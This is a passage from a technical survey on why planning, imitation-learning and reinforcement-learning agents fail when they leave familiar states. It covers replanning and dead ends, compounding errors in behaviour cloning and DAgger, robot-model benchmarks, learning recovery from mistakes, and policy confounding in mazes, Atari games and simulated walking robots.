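The later version was not an official entrant in the 2006 competition, but on the same problems it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. It even reached the goal in 82% of Tireworld attempts, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to easy routes and lucky runs. They thought most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, so they did not conclude that planners could generally ignore probabilities.

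### When optimism leads to a dead end

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux set out what makes a problem difficult for replanners in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007). A later summary, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), lists their conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and it must be able to reduce its risk of reaching a dead end by choosing a different action, with both actions leaving some chance of success. The block-stacking problems of 2004 do not meet these conditions, because a dropped block is never a dead end.

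Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another route takes three steps that always work. A planner that assumes the best outcome picks the first because it is shorter, so the agent succeeds half the time. Replanning doesn't help after a failure, because no plan leads out of a dead end, so the right policy is to take the longer route from the start.

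If failure left the agent where it started, the risky action would be the better choice. The agent would need 1/0.5 = 2 attempts on average, compared with three steps for the other route, and would eventually reach the goal with probability 1. So the same optimistic planner that succeeds half the time in the original problem would act optimally in this one.

In Little and Thiébaux's example, a person stuck on a roof can call for help, which always works, or climb down, which carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome drops the fall from its model and may choose to climb. One that keeps every outcome but minimises the number of steps also chooses to climb. The planner can avoid this mistake by minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the outcomes' probabilities instead, because an outcome that is certain adds nothing to the sum and an unlikely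 one adds a lot.

This last method still evaluates an action by a single path to the goal. Suppose action A leads to one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and both rooms have a sure way to the goal, so A always succeeds. Action B reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The planner minimizes the negative logarithm of a path's probability, which is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for each path through A and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for the successful path through B. It therefore chooses B and fails in 40% of runs.

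Yoon and colleagues tried to reduce such failures with policy rollout, in which the agent simulates each possible first action many times and uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions. In the example with the three-step route, about half the simulations of the risky action would reach the dead end, so the agent would choose the longer route. A prototype clearly improved on FF-Replan in a task where blocks can explode.

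They also proposed drawing several random futures, planning for each as if its outcomes were known in advance, and taking the most common first action. This vote can choose the wrong action. If the risky action succeeds with probability 0.6, it wins the vote because it gives the shortest plan in about 60% of the futures, even though the three-step route never fails. Comparing each action's average success across all the futures would avoid this mistake.

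### When replanning matches a full policy

Replanning can match a policy computed in advance for every state. If the planner considers all outcomes and their probabilities and finds the best action from the current state each time, the agent follows an optimal policy. With a simpler planner, such as the one in FF-Replan, the agent can still be guaranteed to reach the goal if it cannot enter a dead end.

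Suppose the planner always finds a plan of at most L steps, and each outcome it relies on has probability at least p. Each new plan then reaches the goal without a surprise with probability at least p^L. The chance that k plans in a row all fail is at most (1 − p^L)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. In the corridor, each plan has at least a 0.60 chance of success, so the agent needs at most about 1.7 plans on average. If every plan had twenty steps that each worked half the time, the upper bound on that average would be about a million plans, so an agent that is certain to arrive may still take far too long to be useful.

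When dead ends are possible, the agent must plan ahead to avoid them. This may require the planner to account for unlikely outcomes, as in Tireworld, where a spare tyre is useful only if something goes wrong. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that current probabilistic replanners find a solution quickly and can improve it with more time, but don't guarantee that the solution is the best one or that the agent will reach the goal.

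The model must also represent the states that occur and describe the effects of actions well enough for the plans to work. If the model wrongly describes a door as unlocked, replanning more often will not correct it, though the agent could revise the model when the door repeatedly fails to open.

Computing time also limits replanning. FF-Replan failed on some of the larger block-stacking problems in 2004 mainly because FF took too long, even though the blocks stayed still while it planned. In a moving environment, the state may change before the new plan is ready. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as limits of replanning. For example, a rover that arrives after the time window for a measurement cannot get that measurement by replanning.

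Finally, the agent has to detect that something has gone wrong, whether it is a robot or a language-model agent that writes a plan first. If a robot's gripper gives the same reading with or without a glass in it, the robot may drop the glass on the way to the table and carry out the rest of its plan without it.

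## Imitation learning and errors that carry an agent off the demonstrated path

A planner needs a model of what each action does. Nobody has a very good model for folding a shirt, but most people can demonstrate how to do it. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats recorded demonstrations as examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took there. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, even if that person has no special skill.

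The comparison with photographs fails once the policy is in use. A program that mistakes a cat for a dog doesn't affect which photograph it sees next, but a cloned policy's action helps determine its next state. A mistake can therefore take the agent somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. Statisticians call this kind of difference between training inputs and the inputs in use covariate shift. The third agent in the corridor could leave its path only if something knocked it off, but in most tasks a clone can also leave the path through its own mistakes.

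### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the share of steps on which the clone's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. The bound then takes three steps to derive:

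1. Until its first mistake, the clone does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same states as the expert. Its chance of making a first mistake at a given step is therefore at most e on average.
2. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most T × e.
3. After a mistake, the clone may do badly on every remaining step, which adds a cost of at most T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T = T²e. For a clone that errs once in a thousand steps on a 100-step task, this bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, it would be 0.1.

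A car that can never get back on the road after a mistake comes fairly close to the bound. With e = 0.001, it leaves the road in about 9.5% of 100-step runs and spends an average of 4.9 steps per run off the road. In 200-step runs, the average is 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many. More accurate imitation lowers both the chance of leaving the road and the average time off it, but the average still grows almost quadratically with run length as long as the chance of leaving the road during a run is small.

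### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting labels in the states that the learner gets itself into. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the records.
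2. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, mistakes included.
3. For every state the agent visited, the expert gives the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

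To see how this changes the bound, suppose the agent acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Letting the agent act for one more step adds at most u times its chance of a wrong action at that step. Over all T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTe, where e is now the agent's error rate in the states it reaches itself.

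If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 1, the bound on the extra cost in the example is 0.1. If a mistake can lead to a dead end, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger's advantage in this analysis depends on whether the environment allows recovery.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates refer to different states. A policy that has to match the expert both on and off the usual path has more to learn. If this raises its error rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the extra cost is 1. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

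Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned from the game images. More demonstration laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With one lap of data per round, DAgger produced a controller that almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

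In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration started from that position. DAgger's Mario got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the expert labeled those positions with the right actions, and it learned to get out. It covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300.

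### When cloning avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate e as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead studied how well a clone performs after training on n demonstrations. They found that task length need not matter if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. For each recorded action a in state s, this loss is log(1/π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum over a run measures how improbable the whole run is under the policy.

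Let R be the range of the total reward and |Π| the number of policies that the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The run length T does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of the reward range, whether a run takes a hundred steps or a million. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, no longer to T².

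The proof uses the probability that a run contains any mistake, which can vary widely for the same per-step error rate. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a clone makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. One such clone might make a single mistake in one run out of ten, and another might make a hundred mistakes in one run out of a thousand. The second is a hundred times less likely to make a mistake in a given run, but the T²e bound must also hold for the first. The probability of a flawless run is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because their paths are identical until they first disagree, so covariate shift does not affect the calculation.

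The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows with T and the penalty returns. The short formula also requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert's actions in a state vary, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

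Foster and colleagues tested their result on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They gave the clone the same kind of network as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the run. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length because longer sequences require a more complex expert policy, which gave the clone more to imitate.

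*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, training with the logarithmic loss does give results that worsen with the length of the sequence. This mismatch is probably usual in robotics, where the expert is a person who may see or remember things that the robot's input leaves out.

DAgger may still help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that has only recorded demonstrations must master the first action, while one trained with DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

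The guarantee also depends on which runs are in the records. In the corridor, about 40% of a random sample of the expert's runs would include a knock, so a clone trained on them would see how the expert gets out of the side cells. If the designer discards untidy demonstrations, the clone has the same gap as the third agent. Even with complete records, the theorem covers only states that arise when the expert performs the task. It limits how often the clone leaves those states through its own mistakes, but it does not guarantee that the clone will act competently elsewhere.

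### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof depends on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible when the actions are discrete, such as button presses or words. But a steering angle is a real number, so a clone trained on finitely many examples will be slightly off at almost every step. Its errors therefore begin almost immediately, and the outcome depends on whether they shrink or grow over later steps.

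Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitation learner's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve in the states the expert visits. In the tasks they construct, the error when the learned policy acts is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, until it reaches a ceiling. With ε = 0.001 and leaving out the constant, this is about 0.13 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 150. The result applies to any method that learns only from records of the expert's behavior and produces a policy whose action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, apart from random noise with the same distribution in every state.

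A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x be the agent's deviation from the expert's path and u its command, and suppose the next deviation is either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u. The expert knows which rule applies, but the learner doesn't, and the demonstrations contain only x = 0. Near the path, a smooth policy has roughly the form u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05 + k in one case and −1.05 + k in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more.

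In this example, the deviation grows even if the agent does nothing. The full proof uses systems in which deviations die out both when the agent does nothing and when the expert is in control. The learner still fails, because any simple policy that matches the expert on the demonstrated path is unstable in one of two systems, and the records don't show which of the two the learner is controlling. In simulations of such a system, the clone's performance got worse during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random commands did better than every learned policy.

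The 2024 and 2025 results differ because of how closely the learner can match the expert's actions and how the system responds to small errors. A long task carries no extra penalty if the learner can match the actions exactly, but if it can only come close, small errors may grow exponentially, though not in every system. Foster and colleagues, for example, found no penalty in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, partly connect the two results by rounding continuous actions to a finite set and training with the logarithmic loss. The error from rounding then grows only polynomially with T, provided that the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

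Simchowitz and colleagues also found conditions under which plain cloning works with continuous actions. If the expert's runs are spread out enough around the usual path, and the expert's control makes deviations die out, the error in use is at most roughly proportional to T. For some systems that are unstable without control, every method that learns from records alone fails without such data, however complex its policies. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise to some of the expert's runs to spread the data, so that the records show how the expert corrects small deviations.

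### Action chunks

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These models usually produce a chunk of several actions at a time. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model processes another image, so a chunk is a short open-loop plan. At 50 actions per second, a robot that carries out 25 actions from a chunk goes half a second without feedback.

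Giving up feedback can improve a policy because, as in the one-dimensional example, the clone's reaction to its own deviation can make the deviation grow. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks keep the errors under control if the system is stable without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues also saw no exponential growth in errors when they used chunks in their simulations.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares two bounds on how errors grow over T steps: 2^T for single actions and roughly (k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks of k actions. For T = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10³⁰ and 2.6 × 10¹⁰, both far too large to predict anything about a real robot. The study also found that a delayed policy, which bases each action on an earlier state, has the same bound as chunking. The smaller bound therefore comes from predicting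 actions from older states, not from carrying them out in blocks.

Compounding errors only partly explain why chunks help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state. When they depended only on the current state, long stretches without feedback helped much less. With a small dataset of 100 demonstrations, however, the policy still did best when it carried out four actions at a time.

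The disadvantage is that moving an object can invalidate an action chunk that is already under way, as *ForkCast* (2026) points out. The robot tests in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) create this situation by moving the object just as the gripper is about to grasp it.

### Moving the camera, the robot and the objects

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists several models that succeed in 97% to 99% of attempts. The test scenes closely resemble those in the training demonstrations, so these scores are little evidence of how well the models handle different scenes.

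*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for OpenVLA, an openly available model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned by a different method.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
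| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% on the standard tasks. It still performed well with new backgrounds and lighting, but a different starting pose cut its success rate by about two thirds. Of the seven changes, this is the closest to an off-path state, because only the arm's pose differs, while the room, the objects and the laws of motion stay the same. A new camera viewpoint, by contrast, is a change in the environment.

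*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on the standard tasks largely reflect rote memorisation of the training set. According to the survey, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 both scored above 90% on these tasks, but 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A later model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Many of the models in LIBERO-Plus also largely ignored the instruction, according to the survey. A robot that repeats a memorised motion would fail in both ways, reaching for the old position whatever the instruction.

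Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) give more direct evidence in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*. Their program finds demonstrations with observations close to the current one and reuses their action chunks, without training a policy. It reached a success rate of 91.7% on LIBERO. They also examined nine published models and found that the models' actions stayed close to the demonstrations.

Copying alone does not explain the failures, though. Under the changes in LIBERO-Plus, Grachev and colleagues' program lost less of its success rate than any trained policy they evaluated. A copied motion can still work in a changed scene if the program selects a suitable demonstration. The trained models may therefore fail partly because they select learned motions that don't fit the scene.

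Newer models do considerably better, so the 2025 figures are no longer a fair measure of the best models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 84.6% for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, with 96.2% under changed starting poses, close to its 98.2% on the standard tasks. It adds that its method does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

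Both benchmarks change the scene before the robot starts. A robot could pass every test and still be unable to continue after dropping something halfway through a task.

### Demonstrations of recovery

Demonstrators rarely show a robot how to recover from mistakes. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of its episodes. They also report that even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised models put a T-shirt on a hanger in only about 75% of attempts, which they attribute to demonstrations that contain too few mistakes and recoveries.

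DAgger is awkward to apply to a robot arm because a human operator would have to give the right motor command for every moment while the robot was moving itself. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the operator watches and takes control when the robot gets into a bad state, then usually continues the task from there. Hu and colleagues instead split each intervention into recovery, in which the operator brings the robot back to a familiar earlier state, and correction, in which the operator completes the current part of the task. The episode then ends, so that later parts of the task do not begin from states the operator helped to create. The robot trains on both the recoveries and the corrections by ordinary imitation.

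Returning to an earlier state makes no progress on the task and may undo some. Hu and colleagues argue that returning is still worth learning because it is easier than the task itself. For example, a robot can put a shirt back on a table in many positions but has to get it onto the hanger in just one. A robot that can always return to the start of a step can also try again. If each attempt succeeded with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the probability of success would be 0.94 within two attempts and 0.98 within three. In practice, a robot that fails because it has misjudged the shirt may fail the same way again.

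The researchers tested RaC on hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids and packing takeaway boxes with a real two-armed robot, and on a simulated assembly task. RaC outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time. Success also rose in proportion to the number of recovery manoeuvres the robot performed, which suggests that the retries contributed. In terms of the DAgger bound, learning to return keeps the effect of a mistake small, though it would not help with irreversible mistakes such as tearing a shirt.

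*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method Physical Intelligence used to train a robot on both human corrections and its own experience. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the researchers use its predictions to judge whether each recorded action made things better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with this judgement as an extra input that can later be set to select better actions.

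Cloning a failed attempt would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. The judgements let it learn from them instead, and its training data include the states those mistakes led to. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed them and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These figures measure overall reliability, which would improve whether the robot recovered from more mistakes or made fewer, so they don't show which happened.

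Several methods from 2026 need far fewer demonstrations of recovery, or none. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses five to eight human corrections per task and leaves the trained policy unchanged. A vision-language model proposes explanations of why the person stepped in, and the system turns them into a rule that steers the robot in similar situations. On three real tasks, average progress rose from 35.1% to 61.0%, and the corrections carried over to new objects, positions and scenes. OopsieRecover needs fewer corrections than RaC, but the tasks and measures differ too much to compare the success of the two methods. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a still simpler method, in which the arm retraces its path after a detected failure and the same policy tries again. This returns the arm to an earlier position but does not repair any damage.

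*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) tests recovery more directly, by making a robot fail partway through LIBERO tasks that it can still complete. An ordinary vision-language-action model succeeded in 56.3% of these runs. With the proposed method, the model generates a series of future scenes before it starts, then selects one as a visual goal after a failure to guide the robot back towards a familiar state. This raised the success rate to 74.0%. The researchers timed the recovery to match the failures they had caused, so the robot did not have to detect them itself.

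## Reinforcement learning and habits that hold only on the usual path

A cloned policy goes wrong in states that its demonstrator never visited. Reinforcement learning can lead to a similar problem, even though the agent gathers its own experience. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, reaches many different states and learns from the reward which actions work there. As its policy improves, it repeats the same few runs, and its network may start to rely on patterns that exist only in those runs. The agent can then lose its ability to act well in other states.

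In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek trace this loss to what they call policy confounding. The agent's own policy creates a correlation between otherwise unrelated things, and the agent then treats that correlation as a fact about its environment.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a start cell on the left and two goals on the right, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates the correct goal. It sees its location at every step but the signal only once, so it has to remember the colour. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

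During training, the agent settles into a routine. After a green signal it goes up and takes the upper route, and after a purple signal it goes down and takes the lower one. From the second step on, it can forget the signal because its location shows which one it saw. An agent on the upper route must have seen green.

The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which moves the agent from one route to the other. An agent that saw green now fails as follows:

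1. It goes up and follows the upper route.
2. The ice carries it to the lower route.
3. In its recent training, being on the lower route always meant that the signal was purple.
4. It continues to the purple goal and receives −1.

The agent goes straight to a goal, but it is the wrong one. Although the ice is new, the agent could always have walked from one route to the other. Being on the lower route with a green signal was therefore already possible in the original maze, though off the agent's usual path.

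### What the agent needs to know

A state representation is the part of the state that the agent's network uses. *Bad Habits* defines two standards for it.

A representation is Markov if it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full state does, for every state and every action. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location.

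A representation is π-Markov if it meets the Markov condition for the states the agent visits under its policy π and the actions it takes there. On the two usual routes, the location alone is π-Markov after the first step. The agent can choose the best action at every step of its usual runs and still lack information it would need elsewhere.

To test whether a policy has confounded a representation, the researchers compare watching the agent with intervening. A trained agent goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so whenever they watch it arrive there, the reward is +1. If they put the agent there themselves, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A representation is confounded if such an intervention changes the reward or the next state that it predicts. The researchers prove that this happens whenever a policy makes it possible to leave out a variable that the smallest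 Markov representation needs.

### How training erases a correct rule

An agent that explores at random reaches each goal after either signal, so location alone doesn't predict the reward. At that stage, the signal helps the network predict it. Once the agent settles into its two routes, the signal no longer helps, and thousands of nearly identical runs can overwrite what the agent learned before.

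The researchers observed this in the network itself. They gave it the same history of observations twice, with the colour of the signal switched the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect near the end of the upper route, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal affected the agent's actions only at the start.

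How quickly old experience disappears depends on the learning algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, is on-policy, meaning it learns only from runs of the current policy. Deep Q-networks (DQN) are off-policy. They store past experiences in a replay buffer and keep learning from them, so their training data come from both older and newer policies.

The researchers trained PPO and DQN agents in three mazes and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. PPO's reward in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell once the agent had committed to a route, while its reward in the original mazes stayed high. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled.

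DQN's advantage depended on the size of the buffer. The agent coped with the ice when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its performance in the altered maze declined when the buffer held only 10,000. A standard buffer discards the oldest experiences first, so after 100,000 steps the larger buffer still contains the agent's earliest exploration, while the smaller buffer covers only the last tenth of its training.

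### Random actions and rare experiences

Random actions can keep unusual states in the training data. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN coped with the ice even with the small buffer if it kept taking 10% of its actions at random. PPO's performance no longer declined when random actions replaced 20% of its choices.

The same remedy, adding random actions during training, failed in Key2Door, a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent must fetch the key before it goes to the door, but it sees only its location. In training it always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key, and it tends to go straight to the door.

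Figures in *Breaking Habits*, Suau's follow-up paper, suggest a reason. In its version of the corridor, an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door. With two possible actions, an optimal agent drops to that 90% when a fifth of its choices are random. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83% of those visits. Noise therefore adds plenty of variety but very few examples of the one situation the agent needs to practise, which is being beside the door without the key.

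Adding more random actions isn't always an option. On a path beside a cliff, frequent random steps can make a detour the best policy, so the agent learns to solve a different problem. On a real machine, random actions may also be dangerous.

*Breaking Habits* instead gives rare experiences more weight. Methods such as PPO adjust the probability of an action according to how well it turned out. One measure is the action's value Q, the average total reward that follows it. Another is its advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the agent's situation as the network represents it.

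Suppose the network ignores the key, and the agent takes the best action 90% of the time. In the cell beside the door, moving right has these values:

| Situation | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.994 |

If training uses Q, each ordinary run strengthens the habit of moving right, and the rare failure without the key has no effect because its value is zero. If training uses the advantage, the ordinary run has hardly any effect and the failure has a large one.

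PPO agents that trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three mazes, while agents that trained on Q did badly in the altered ones. PPO normally uses advantages, but Suau suspects that it failed in the first paper because most PPO programs also normalise them, rescaling the values in each batch to a standard spread. A batch of ordinary runs with tiny advantages then has a large effect again. When he added this step, the agents failed the Key2Door test.

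Larger training batches, which are more likely to include rare cases, helped in two of the mazes but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. The agents that trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes there, so some of their robustness may come from more varied experience and not directly from the weighting.

All these results come from the same three grid worlds, which the researchers designed to show the problem. *Bad Habits* leaves open how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks, and Suau draws no conclusion about whether advantages help in complex tasks.

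### Memorised sequences in Atari games

If an environment is deterministic and every run starts in the same state, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions, in effect following a fixed plan.

Atari games, for years a standard test for reinforcement learning, allowed an agent to do well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. The original console had no source of randomness, and the emulator started each game in the same state. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem using the Brute, a program that records which sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally tries a variation. They report that in an earlier study it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

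Sticky actions are meant to penalise memorisation. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If each of twenty actions differs from the one before, the chance that all twenty happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The table compares average scores with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
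|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. But the agents also trained with sticky actions, so these scores measure whether a method can learn in a noisy game. They don't show that a DQN agent trained without noise would cope if noise appeared later.

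Machado and colleagues also considered starting each test from a different position, for example one that a human player had reached. This puts the agent in unfamiliar situations, but the game is deterministic after that, so programs like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions disturb play throughout the game. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, makes them the default. They usually lower scores there too, but Rainbow, a more advanced method, still scores higher than DQN.

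Witty and colleagues tested trained DQN agents. Besides editing the starting position in Amidar, they used three methods to put an agent in states that the ordinary game allows but its own policy would avoid. They let it take over from a human player or from another trained agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. These states hurt performance less than the edited ones did.

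The agents showed little sign of detecting that they were in trouble. They consistently overestimated their future reward in both kinds of unfamiliar state, whereas in ordinary play their estimates were only slightly off and were too high about as often as too low.

Longer training slightly reduced the agents' ability to handle these changes, even as their ordinary scores rose. This fits the late decline in the Frozen T-Maze. The most effective remedy was to begin each training game with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the reward after human starts and in all the edited games.

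Random play could never have produced the positions in the edited games, so the benefit there must come from something the agent learned that carried over to them. One possible explanation, from Weltevrede and colleagues, is that a network is more likely to ignore irrelevant differences between states, such as the colour of the background, if it has seen many different states in which the same action is best. They therefore recommend training on as many reachable states as possible, even when the test states will be unreachable.

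### A relay race between simulated robots

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had one trained agent control a simulated walking robot, then handed control to another agent mid-run. Both agents had learned the same task with the same body, and the environment was unchanged, but the robot could still fall over after the handover, which is a more practical failure than a low score in Amidar.

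The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four groups of algorithms. They kept the 100 runs with the highest reward out of each agent's 200, and took five states from each of those runs. The original agents rarely fell when they continued from these states, so if another agent takes over and falls, the fall is due to that agent and not to an unrecoverable state.

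The next table gives the percentage of falls for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the agent for varying its actions. Each new agent takes over from one that learned with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, after handover | PPO, own states | PPO, after handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 38.0 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
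| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4 | 32.6 | 0.9 | 56.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the falls to differences in the agents' postures. Each agent keeps its balance by holding the upper body in a particular position, which differs even between agents that learned with the same algorithm. When the researchers mapped the states of six Humanoid agents, they found hardly any overlap between agents. An agent that takes over from another has to change the robot's posture to its own without losing balance, which it has never practised. The Ant is an exception because a robot with four legs is hard to tip over.

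The study concludes that the agents may have memorised actions for a small set of states instead of learning to balance in general. *Bad Habits* treats the result as a simple form of policy confounding. The test can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether an agent forgot how to handle the other posture or never learned to.

The results also suggest that replay buffers give only limited protection against unfamiliar states. SAC did better than PPO on the three less stable robots, but TD3, another off-policy method, fell in 60.5% of handovers between TD3 Humanoids. Old experiences protected DQN in a small maze, where early exploration could reach most of the relevant states. In the Humanoid's much larger state space, an agent may never have been in the other agent's posture. Humanoid agents trained against disturbed observations still fell in 77.0% of handovers between themselves.

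Unlike the Amidar agents, the SAC agents had some warning of failure. A Humanoid agent's average estimate of its future reward was about 590 in its own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states from which it carried on successfully, and 103 in those from which it fell. This doesn't contradict the overestimates in Amidar, because an estimate can drop sharply and still be too high. Since the estimate was lowest where the agent went on to fall, it can help to identify states that need practice.

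Lan and colleagues' method, self-trajectory augmentation, starts some training runs from states that the agent visited earlier and once handled well. Out of five such states, it picks the one with the lowest current value estimate. In Humanoid tests where one agent took over from another, the method cut the SAC agents' failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% without hurting their ordinary performance. Picking old states at random reduced the rate only to 19.7%.

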